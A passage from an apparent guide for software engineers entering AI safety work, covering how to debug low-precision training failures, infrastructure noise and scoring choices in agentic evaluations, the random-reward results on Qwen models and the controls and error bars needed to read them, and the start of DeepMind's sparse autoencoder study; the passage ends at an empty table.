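Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, compares each part of a suspect program with a trusted one. Like Amazon's Plumbline, it compares the suspect program's error with the error that low precision alone causes in the trusted one. It then looks for the earliest part of the model where the ratio of the first error to the second rises and stays high. Its first diagnosis was right in 80% of the test cases and cost about $30 per case on average.

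The developers in the 70 cases mostly worked by hand, using methods that would be familiar to any software engineer. In over 60% of cases, they switched settings on and off or cut the problem down to a small example. In about half, they compared the output with another program's.

### When a run produces NaN or the loss jumps

The same methods work on a training run, but the order matters because each full attempt may take hours. A sensible order is:

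1. Keep the last good checkpoint, the batches that followed it and the seed, then replay the failure. If it happens again, the engineer can test explanations in minutes. If it doesn't, hardware or an operation that varies between runs becomes a suspect.
2. Look at the size of the gradients before the failure. In the unstable runs in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025), the loss jumped suddenly but the gradients had usually been growing for some time. Steady growth suggests a systematic error, while a single spike may come from a strange batch.
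3. Find the first tensor that contains infinity or NaN, going through the forward pass and then the backward pass. The NaN in the loss may have started many layers earlier. In fp16 an occasional infinite gradient is normal, because loss scaling skips that step, but a long series of skipped steps is not.
4. Replay the failure in fp32. If it persists, the cause is probably the data, the learning rate or the code. If it disappears, try both 16-bit formats. A fault that bf16 cures is probably one of range, and a fault that fp16 cures is probably one of precision.
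5. In reinforcement learning, compare the two programs' probabilities before the first update, when every ratio should be 1. VeRL-Omni's *Common Pitfalls* describes a fault that showed up as an average ratio of 0.99996, which most people would read as 1. The largest difference is worth checking too, because an average can hide a few extreme tokens.
6. Change the learning rate or the clipping limit last. Either may save the run, but it can also hide the cause.

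Step 4 may show that precision is the cause without showing where the problem arises. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) narrowed down a failure that users had been reporting for over two years, in which the loss of a small GPT-2 model exploded after several thousand steps in bf16. The failure occurred only with flash attention, which saves memory by computing attention in blocks.

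They recorded the order of the training data from a failed run and reused it every time. Turning off the blocks made no difference. Replacing flash attention in the second layer alone fixed the problem, and using it only in that layer brought the problem back. Within that layer, computing only the attention output in fp32 was enough to keep training stable. The rounding errors in the output tended to have the same sign, so they built up from step to step instead of cancelling. A small change to the calculation removed the bias, and the model then trained normally in bf16.

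## Evaluation scores that depend on the computing setup

The same model can also get different scores on the same test because one cluster gave it more memory than another. An evaluation is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that measure what a model does. In older evaluations, the model answered a question and a program checked the answer, so the machine hardly affected the score. In an agentic evaluation, the model works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a share of a machine's resources. The model installs packages, writes programs and runs tests over many turns, all of which takes memory, processor time and elapsed time. Software engineers already know most of this technology.

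### One model under six resource limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when the company ran the benchmark on its own cluster, the scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

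The cause was how the cluster enforced its limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Container software has two settings, a guaranteed amount and a hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure. If that figure was 2 GB and a program briefly needed 2.1 GB, the cluster killed the container. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

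Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to none at all.

| Hard limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Lowest |
| Three times that | 2.1% | Within noise of the lowest |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Chance alone would produce a six-point gap less than one time in a hundred. Increasing computing resources to three times the recommended amount greatly reduced container crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the tasks that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Increasing them further reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if the agent had solved every task saved from a crash, those tasks would account for less than half of the rise. The rest came from methods that work only with plenty of memory, such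 as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

When containers keep failing, an engineer who runs a web service would normally raise the resource limit until the failures stop. Here, the engineer would have ended up with the setting in the last row of the table, which had the fewest errors but made the evaluation a partly different test.

The limit can also favour one model over another. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which works under either limit.

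Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) covers other companies' models and reports that removing the limits, including those on time, raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by roughly 5–10%, so memory explains only part of the gain. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing programs, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 percentage points. With 227 problems and ten attempts at each, that is about 35 more successes in 2,270. Anthropic gives no significance test, and some of the gain may be luck.

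### Whether six points is a lot

A six-point difference is large at the top of a leaderboard. In a snapshot of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 rankings by the data company Snorkel AI, the leading combination of agent and model scored 84.7% and the ninth scored 78.4%, so losing six points would have dropped the leader to eighth. For the revised version of the benchmark, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64%, GPT-6 Astra at 87.27% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.77% on 1 October.

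Those three models ran in the same harness, the program that passes a model's commands to the container and returns the output. If they also had the same limits, more memory would probably have raised all three scores. The risk is greater when someone compares figures that two companies measured on their own clusters. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of any lead under 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. This is a rule of thumb from one benchmark and mostly one company's models, and it may be too generous. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending only on which run they picked. (Standard errors, which put a size on that kind of chance, come up with the random rewards that appeared to improve a model.)

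Anthropic proposes specifying both settings for each task, with the hard limit high enough to prevent accidental kills but low enough that the score stays within noise of the score under the strict limit. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that limit was three times the recommended amount. "Within noise" is a weak standard, though, because with few runs almost any difference falls within it. Scores in this range still differed by nearly 2 points, about the gap between first and third place at Vals AI.

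A benchmark can also publish a limit without enforcing it. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, recorded an 8 GB memory limit for each container, but containers could exceed it. The prompt also stated how much memory the agent had, so anyone changing the limit would have to change the prompt too, or the agent would plan around the wrong number.

In response, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks in May 2026, including eight whose resource budgets were too small for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. For version 4.0, the team used Anthropic's method to reset time, processor and memory limits, and gave every task eight hours. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

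### How a large evaluation runs

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An engineer supplies a dataset of tasks, which Inspect calls samples, code that lets the model work on them, and a scorer. Running 1,000 samples is much like running a large batch job.

Software engineers are already familiar with concurrency, which Inspect uses to work on many samples at once. According to UK AISI's *Parallelism*, running more samples at once finishes the work faster, but Inspect then writes finished samples to the log less often, so an interruption loses more of them.

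Each sample calls the model through its provider's API, which limits how many requests a customer can send. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* describes how Inspect handles this limit. By default, Inspect starts with 20 requests at a time and raises this to as many as 100. If the provider replies that there are too many, Inspect cuts the number by a fifth. If the provider has an internal fault, Inspect stops increasing the number but doesn't cut it, since sending fewer requests won't end an outage. It retries in both cases, waiting 3 seconds at first and 25 minutes by the tenth request. Software engineers who have connected an online shop to a payments company have written similar code.

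The model's commands run in containers, so an engineer needs to know how to plan capacity. With Docker, a common container system, Inspect by default runs up to twice as many containers as there are processors. An engineer can raise this limit, but overloaded containers become unstable and cause samples to fail.

A scorer may compare the output with the right answer or use another model to grade it. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to rescore saved outputs without calling the evaluated model again, so fixing a mistake in the scorer need not require another overnight run.

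Working with logs requires the skills engineers know as observability. The Inspect framework records each sample's errors and retries and every change in the number of requests. If the whole program crashes, a separate database keeps unsaved samples for three days.

Maintaining an evaluation involves an equivalent of continuous integration, the practice of testing every change automatically before accepting it. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by how a change affects old results. A change to the first number means running everything again, a change to the second means regrading saved runs, and a change to the third means the old scores still stand. Raising the memory limit changes the first number. Developers of software libraries number versions in a similar way to warn users about changes that will break their programs.

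Even the number of samples run at once can affect the score. Suppose a task takes 12 minutes of work and has a 15-minute limit. If the engineer doubles the number of samples running at once and each now spends 5 minutes waiting for the provider, the task needs 17 minutes and fails. The evaluation finishes sooner, but the model scores lower. To address this, Inspect offers a working limit, described in UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, that excludes most waiting time. It needs an ordinary time limit as a backstop because it can undercount working time.

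A slow provider can have the same effect. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the API was slower when busy, but it didn't measure this. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) used a provider's "fast" service for Terminal-Bench and the standard service for the other tests. It discloses this because Terminal-Bench has time limits, but it doesn't measure the effect on scores either.

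### Tasks that never finish

Suppose a model would solve 600 of 1,000 tasks if every attempt finished, so its true score is 60%. Eighty attempts time out, and 16 of those would have succeeded. The engineer sees 584 successes among 920 finished attempts. In a report on a web service it might be reasonable to set aside requests that failed because of an outage. Doing the same here gives

584 / 920 = 63.5%

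Dropping the tasks that time out makes the score too high because they are harder than average. Only 20% of them would have succeeded, against 60% overall. If 60% of them would have succeeded, or 48 of the 80, dropping them would leave 552 successes out of 920, which is still 60%. So it is safe to drop missing tasks only if they are as easy as the rest, and there is usually little reason to expect this. In Anthropic's runs under the strict limit, most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway.

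Counting all 80 as failures gives 58.4%, which is correct if the time limit is part of the test but too low if the goal is to measure what the model could do with enough time. The engineer doesn't know the figure of 16, so she can say only that the score with enough time lies between 58.4% (none would have succeeded) and 66.4% (all would have). To narrow this range, she has to run the 80 again with more time.

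Teams follow different rules for scoring failures. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the model, whatever the cause, to avoid inflating scores. LatticeFlow's *Python Scorers* recommends not counting a timeout against the model, since recording a zero "would quietly bias the metric downwards". Its example is a test of whether a system rejects a harmful input, where a missing reply leaves the answer unknown. A timeout is more informative when an agent has spent eight hours on a task without finishing.

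*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, separates failures by cause. It excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure or a cancellation, but still scores runs in which the agent used up the memory. This is probably the best of these rules, although the cause can be hard to assign, as Anthropic found. When a cluster kills a container for slightly exceeding a limit that another cluster would not have enforced, both the agent and the cluster contributed to the failure.

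Inspect still scores a sample that reaches its time limit, nearly always as "incorrect", but gives no score to one that stops with an exception. By default, the first such error ends the whole evaluation. Engineers who don't want an error to stop an overnight run can set Inspect to tolerate errors, and it then leaves those samples out of the average. So if custom code has its own timer and doesn't catch the exception, the same slow task may count as a failure or be left out, depending on which timer runs out first.

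UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error and one reply from a grading model that Inspect can't parse. Accuracy is 1/2. If the error had happened while the model being tested was working, and the engineer had set Inspect to score unfinished work, accuracy could have been 1/3. Both figures are hard to interpret without the number of samples used to calculate them.

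### Retries, fallbacks and caches

Retrying a sample is harmless when the fault has nothing to do with the model. If a network cable fails, for example, the retry replaces a missing measurement with a real one. Retrying becomes a problem when the model's own choices caused the crash.

Suppose that on 100 of the 1,000 tasks, the agent picks at random between a heavy method that always runs out of memory and a light one that always works. It solves about 50 of them, plus 550 of the other 900, for a score of 60%. If the pipeline retries every crash until the attempt finishes, the agent eventually picks the light method on all 100, and the score rises to 65%, even though the other 900 tasks still get only one attempt each. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns about this and advises checking afterwards whether retried samples scored differently from the rest. A difference would suggest that retries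 biased the score but wouldn't prove it, because the tasks that crash may have been easier or harder to begin with.

Choosing among finished runs can have the same effect. *SkillsBench* (2026), which measures how much written instructions called skills help agents, selects three runs per task for each condition, using a timeout only when no run with a normal pass or fail is available. If an agent solves a task in half its attempts and times out in the other half, the three selected runs could all be successes. This would distort the comparison between agents with and without skills less if timeouts were equally common in both conditions, but skills that help an agent finish sooner would make timeouts less common in the condition that uses them.

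A fallback sends a request to another model when the first can't answer. This suits a web service, whose customers would rather have a slightly worse answer than none, but in an evaluation the score then measures a mixture of models. Suppose the first model answers 920 of 1,000 requests and solves 552 of them, and a weaker model takes the other 80 and solves 24. The score is 57.6%. The first model would have solved 48 of those 80, so it would have scored 60% alone. Counting the 80 as failures gives 55.2%.

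When Anthropic's safety filters stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering a request during an evaluation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could take over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in the main index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Some evaluators allowed the switch, to measure what a customer would get, while others tried to measure Fable 5 by itself. Evaluators using the coding tool Claude Code had to search for the switch because the tool recorded it in a separate log event, not in the answer (*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*). When the next version came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) stated alongside the score that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output, so readers could decide whether a score for that mixture was what they wanted.

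Caching also saves money in production, where identical requests should get identical answers. Evaluators often send the same request several times on purpose, because a model's answers vary. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five is

1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%

A cache that returns the first answer five times leaves this at 60%. The average score over many tasks would still be about right, but the five repeats would be identical, so the result would look far more certain than it is.

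Inspect avoids this by including the number of the repeat in the key it uses to look up saved answers, though UK AISI's *Caching* also shows how to turn this off. The key also includes the model's name, which can cause a different error. A name such as "gpt-5.5" may point to a newer version next week, while the cache still returns the old version's answers. An engineer who resumes an evaluation after an update could then average scores from two models. Using a name that includes the version's date prevents this.

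### BlueDot's list

BlueDot has published a list of safety work for engineers without deep machine learning knowledge. It was written for people who had finished BlueDot's technical course, so they weren't complete beginners. The list has three parts:

- **Scaling research:** spreading single-GPU experiments over many GPUs, turning notebooks that take days into programs that take hours, making evaluations reliable, and building dashboards that show which samples failed and why.
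- **Building tools:** improving evaluation frameworks such as Inspect, tools for examining the inside of models, and systems for running open models.
- **Contributing to research directly:** testing a known safety technique on another model, or repeating a published experiment with one thing changed.

BlueDot says engineers doing the first kind of work don't need to know how to design a loss function, and can usually get the context they need by asking researchers good questions. Anthropic's case supports this for evaluations. Finding the fault required noticing that two scores disagreed, knowing how containers enforce memory limits, and changing one thing at a time, but no calculus.

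BlueDot's examples of making evaluations reliable include handling API timeouts gracefully and "implementing automatic retries for failed samples". It presents these as plain engineering, but either can change the score. An engineer who asks a researcher only "Should I retry failed samples?" may well get a yes. It would be more useful to ask which failures the model could have caused. The engineer needs some experimental design here, which is quicker to learn than deep machine learning but is missing from the list.

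The advice is less convincing for distributed training, which BlueDot puts in the same category. Evaluation pipelines are a safer place to start. BLOOM's clipping fault arose in distributed training, and an engineer who didn't know which weights were copies would have had trouble recognising it.

BlueDot's guide to a first project suggests setting aside 20 to 40 hours to fix a few issues in a safety tool, repeat and extend one finding, or repair a paper's hard-to-run code. A reader pointed out that choosing a suitable paper could take much of that time, which seems right. One project that would fit is to run a few dozen tasks from a published agentic evaluation at the recommended memory limit and at three times that limit, then publish both scores with a count of unfinished samples. BlueDot's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* adds that people with a strong portfolio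 should apply for jobs first, because hiring managers say applicants often underestimate their own experience.

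## Random rewards that appeared to improve a model

Researchers can be wrong about why a score rose even when the evaluation ran correctly. In 2025, a team led by University of Washington researchers trained a language model with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 points. The gain was not caused by a bug, and it cast doubt on other papers that had credited similar gains to their own training methods. Avoiding that kind of error takes experimental design, which engineers don't learn by debugging.

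### Five ways to reward an answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights that many researchers were then using to test reinforcement learning methods. They used GRPO with groups of 16 answers to each question, and between runs they changed only the rule that decides which answers earn a reward. The main test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

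| Reward | An answer earns 1 point if | Gain after 300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | It is right | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | It matches a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin lands heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | It contains a box with something in it | 13.8 points |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

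The team then trained eight more models. General-purpose Qwen models improved with most of the rewards. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with incorrect or random rewards.

### A hypothesis that could fail

Suppose a researcher has just invented the majority-vote reward and hypothesizes that the model improves because the majority is usually right. Before training anything, she should write down what result would prove her wrong. A reward that doesn't depend on the majority answer should do much worse, so if it does nearly as well, her explanation fails.

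The random reward is the control for this hypothesis. It removes the supposed cause but keeps the questions, the algorithm and the amount of training the same. Without this control, she would credit her method with all 27.1 points. The comparison lets her credit the votes with about 6, assuming that their effect simply adds to the gain from random rewards.

Shao and colleagues also checked the control by setting the chance of a reward to zero. Every answer's reward then equals the group's average, so all the gradients are zero and the model can't change. The model didn't change, as predicted. Engineers can rarely predict the exact result of a training experiment, so it is worth running one when they can.

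The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random and similar rewards as a routine control. *TR-ICRL* (2026) used such a control to test a method that puts reward messages in a model's prompt and has the model try again. False messages gave lower accuracy than real ones but higher accuracy than the ordinary model. Some of the benefit therefore came from being told to reconsider. Without the control, all of it would have seemed to come from the reward messages.

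### Python that never ran

Shao and colleagues found that 65% of the untrained Qwen model's answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output and wrote that down. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with random rewards, as many as 95.6% of answers contained code. The training may have taught the model no mathematics and only made it use code more often.

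The correlation alone doesn't show that using code helps the model answer correctly, because the model might have been using code mainly on easier problems. So the team forced the untrained model to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose to 64.4%. The same sentence cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

They also tried the reverse, giving a reward only if the answer contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping, which fits the explanation. But the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the only cause. A researcher who had looked only at the correlation would have missed this. They applied this control to the correct, incorrect and format rewards, but not to the random one, where it would have been most interesting.

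### A second model family

A researcher who tests a method only on Qwen may wrongly conclude that it improves language models in general. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that trains on majority votes and one that trains on a single example. Both improved Qwen models but often didn't improve the other models.

Results from a second model family can be overgeneralised too, because random rewards sometimes help models other than Qwen. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues gave random rewards to a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger model's answers, and it improved about as much as Qwen had. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), incorrect and random rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. A model's existing ability on the task seems to matter more than who made the model.

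### Questions the model had already seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. Qwen's training data had almost certainly contained the MATH-500 problems, which is called contamination.

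Wu and colleagues compared two explanations for the gains from random rewards. Either training helped the model retrieve memorised answers, or Qwen is so good at mathematics that even noisy training helps it. If the second were right, random rewards should also work on problems the model had never seen, so the team trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

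Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. Random rewards raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME competition by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, held after the model's release, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Someone who looked only at the older tests could easily have concluded that random rewards improve reasoning.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. But besides contamination, the arithmetic test also changed the training questions and the task, which was calculating long decimals rather than solving competition problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated problems, and some of their OLMo models improved a great deal with random rewards. So contamination probably inflated the MATH-500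 gains, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### An untrained model that scored too low

A reported gain also depends on the baseline score. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, gave for untrained models with official or standardised scores. Most of the papers had reported baselines that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's official or standardised score.

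Shao and colleagues' own appendix shows how easily this can happen. They gave the untrained Qwen model several prompts:

| Prompt | Score without training |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen's default | 49.4% |
| The words "Math Problem" before the question | 55.8% |
| A prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another project | 63.2% |
| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8% |

Random rewards had brought the model to 70.8%, only 2 points above what a paragraph of nonsense achieved in no time at all. (Other nonsense didn't always work.)

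Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers, so they couldn't rule out that a better prompt might also raise the trained model's score and leave the gain unchanged. Shao and colleagues' runs suggest it wouldn't, because training with any of the first three prompts ended at a similar score. Measured from 63.2%, the gain from random rewards would be about 8 points instead of 21.

The remedy is to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. If a researcher tries twenty settings for her own method and one for the baseline, part of the difference she measures comes from the extra tuning. Tuning the baseline is tedious because any gain there reduces the improvement she can report.

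The scoring program can also distort the baseline. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes a science question that a model answered correctly before and after training. Before training, it wrote "The correct answer is B", and afterwards it put the B in a box. A scoring program that looked only in boxes marked the first answer wrong. Across 500 such questions, this program reported a gain of 30.6 points, while one that could read both formats reported 9.8. In four pairs of trained and untrained models, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the change in format. In a pair of larger models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

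### One change at a time

Random rewards should have no effect on average. If eight of 16 answers randomly receive a reward, GRPO reinforces those eight and suppresses the other eight. It makes no difference if most of the rewarded answers are correct, because then most of the suppressed ones are correct too.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from clipping, the safety feature that had caused trouble in Hugging Face's precision experiment. With their limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.4% before the program ignores further rewards for it, though it still applies penalties. A token at 85% would have to reach 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never removes its rewards. Training would then gradually favour what the model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case is to write code.

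They tested this by removing clipping in three ways. When they turned it off in the code, the average gain disappeared, but results varied widely with the random seed and some runs still reached high scores. The other two ways changed the batch sizes so that clipping never occurred. Those scores stayed flat, but the runs made only an eighth as many updates. Anyone who had tried only the batch-size changes might have attributed the flat scores to the absence of clipping, when too little training could also explain them.

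Chen and colleagues ran the same model repeatedly with and without clipping and got nearly the opposite result. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. This calculation is less convincing than the runs, because the larger part averages out to zero over many random rewards, while a small push that always goes the same way adds up.

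Oertell, Zhan and colleagues changed the algorithm instead. With random rewards, two algorithms designed to follow the true gradient left the score flat. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. They measure damage as the reinforcement that correct answers lose compared with correct rewards. If c of G answers are correct, the average damage is

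c × (G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the formula gives 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This value equals the reinforcement that correct rewards would have given, so the formula explains why a strong model has little to lose from random rewards, but not why it improves.

Mao and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, changing only the starting model. They used two saved versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training had moved to more carefully chosen data. Both learned from the same stored answers, with the same coin tosses deciding which were rewarded. Over 16 runs on the later version's answers, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. The same number of correct answers happened to be rewarded for both versions, so that can't explain the difference.

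Researchers still disagree about why random rewards appeared to help. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in the abstract of their paper's first version, then proposed clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations, more than one of which may be right. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

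### Luck in the questions

Some of a gain can also be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to measure this for language models. If a model solves a share p of n questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% range is about two standard errors either way. It describes how much the score would vary if someone drew a new set of similar questions.

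| Score | Questions | Standard error | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 500 | 2.0 points | ±4 points |
| 50% | 30 | 9.1 points | ±18 points |

The 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 is about seven standard errors, so chance in the choice of questions doesn't explain it. AIME has only 30 questions. Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each, which reduces the random variation in the model's answers but not the variation due to the choice of questions. They warn that differences under about 2 points on AIME may not mean much. That threshold seems too low, since a single question is worth 3.3 points.

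When two models answer the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise. Suppose models A and B take a test of 500 questions:

| | B solves it | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A solves it** | 290 | 60 |
| **A fails** | 40 | 110 |

A scores 70% and B scores 66%. If the engineer treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, and a lead of 4 could easily be noise. But both models found 110 of the questions too hard and 290 easy enough, and those 400 questions don't help to separate them. Only the 100 on which they disagree do:

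difference = (60 − 40) / 500 = 4 points

standard error = √(60 + 40 − 20²/500) / 500 ≈ 2 points

The 95% range is now roughly 0.1 to 7.9 points, which just excludes zero. This gain in precision requires only that the engineer saved the result for every question, not just the totals.

### Luck in the training run

These standard errors treat each trained model as fixed. They can show that one trained copy of A beats one trained copy of B, but a claim about a training method also has to hold when someone retrains with a different seed. Rahtz found this out when only one of three identical runs worked.

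Suppose three runs of a new method beat the baseline by 12, 1 and −1 points. The average is again 4, but the standard deviation of the three is 7, so the standard error is 7/√3, or about 4. Three runs give a poor estimate of the spread, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about ±17 points. Testing each model on 5,000 questions instead of 500 would hardly change the interval.

Mao and colleagues found that results can vary widely between runs. When their later OLMo version learned from the earlier one's answers, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. A team that did only one run and happened to get the best one could have published a gain of 66 points.

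Running more seeds takes a lot of compute. Each run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. Testing five rewards on ten models takes 50 runs with one seed each, or about 9,600 GPU-hours, and three seeds would take about 28,800. One compromise is to repeat only the runs that the main claim depends on.

The choice of models can be a third source of variation. Lyu's 95% range for the format share, 77% to 87%, accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of models. Lyu checks the latter separately by leaving out one pair of models at a time, which changes the result by only a few points. This is reassuring about the four pairs tested, but four pairs give little evidence about the next model someone trains.

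### Deciding on the analysis first

A researcher who looks at the results before choosing how to analyse them can find a gain where none exists. Suppose training has done nothing and she tests ten checkpoints, each on its own 500 questions, with a standard error of 2 points. The best of the ten will on average score about 3 points above the model's true score, and if she reports that checkpoint, she will be presenting noise as an improvement.

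The choice of scoring program gives her even more freedom. Lyu scored identical answers with several public programs, and the largest and smallest gains typically differed by 15 points. This matters even if nobody cheats, because people fix a program that shows no gain, thinking it is broken, but seldom recheck one that shows a large gain.

To avoid being misled, researchers can write down, before training starts, the benchmark, the prompt, the scoring program, the checkpoint, the number of seeds and the smallest gain that would count. Amazon's engineers did much the same when they set Plumbline's tolerance before seeing any differences. Shao and colleagues' rule for the checkpoint is to report the score at the final step, averaged over ten steps. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label what they find as a new hypothesis and test it on new runs.

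### What A/B testing doesn't prepare an engineer for

Many software engineers have already done experiments of this kind. In an A/B test, an online shop randomly shows half its visitors the old page and half a new one, then compares how many in each group buy something. Engineers who run these tests know about control groups and standard errors, and they know not to stop a test as soon as the results look good. Some also run A/A tests, in which both groups see the same page, to check that the system reports no difference. This experience prepares them well and probably puts them ahead of many newcomers who know more machine learning.

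The numbers are much smaller in research, though. With 100,000 visitors per page and 5% of them buying, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1 percentage points. A research engineer may have 500 questions and three runs. The questions also aren't really equivalent to visitors, because training one model with each method is more like showing the new page only in Leeds and the old one only in Bristol. The shop would be comparing only two cities, however many people visited.

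When a shop tests a new page against its old one, random assignment spreads rich and poor visitors evenly between the pages, along with differences the engineer never thought of. No such procedure spreads contamination or a bad prompt evenly between two training methods, so the research engineer has to think of each problem and design a control for it. The shop's old page is also usually a strong baseline, because the company has spent years improving it. In research, the person who hopes to beat the baseline often sets it up, so it may be weaker.

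The question an A/B test has to answer is usually already decided, because somebody wants to launch the new page. Research engineers often have to help choose the question, as when Google DeepMind decided to cut back on sparse autoencoders.

The largest difference is that researchers need to know why a result improved. The shop wants sales, so if the new page sells more, the shop can adopt it without knowing why. Random rewards raised a model's score from 49.4% to 70.8% on 500 old mathematics problems, but nobody needed a higher score on those problems. Researchers wanted to know whether a training method teaches a model to reason, so they had to find out where the 21 points came from.

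## Google DeepMind's decision to cut back on sparse autoencoders

Researchers use controls and baselines to interpret experiments, but they also need research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and experiments are worth the time. Google DeepMind's decision to cut back on sparse autoencoders is a well-documented example. Its interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, had spent much of 2024 improving the method. In March 2025 the team published negative results from a practical test of it and gave the method lower priority.

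A sparse autoencoder is a small second network used to interpret a language model's activations, the list of numbers each layer produces as the model reads each token. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model mixes many concepts together in it. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original list from it. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many entries at once. Researchers call the longer list's entries latents, and hope that each will stand for one concept a person can name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, which researchers could turn up to make a chatbot mention the bridge in every reply.

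Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so researchers tried to reduce the error in the rebuilt activations while using as few latents as possible. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the DeepMind team calls this a tactical mistake. The error went down, but nobody knew how low it had to go or what a lower error would let them do.

### A test on harmful requests

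Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They wanted a task with a measurable result that mattered to people outside interpretability, and on which sparse autoencoders might have an advantage over other methods.

The rival method was a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A short training run on labelled examples sets the weights. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar data, but they expected a classifier limited to a few latents to do better on unfamiliar data because it would have fewer accidental patterns to pick up.

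| | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
| --- | --- | --- |
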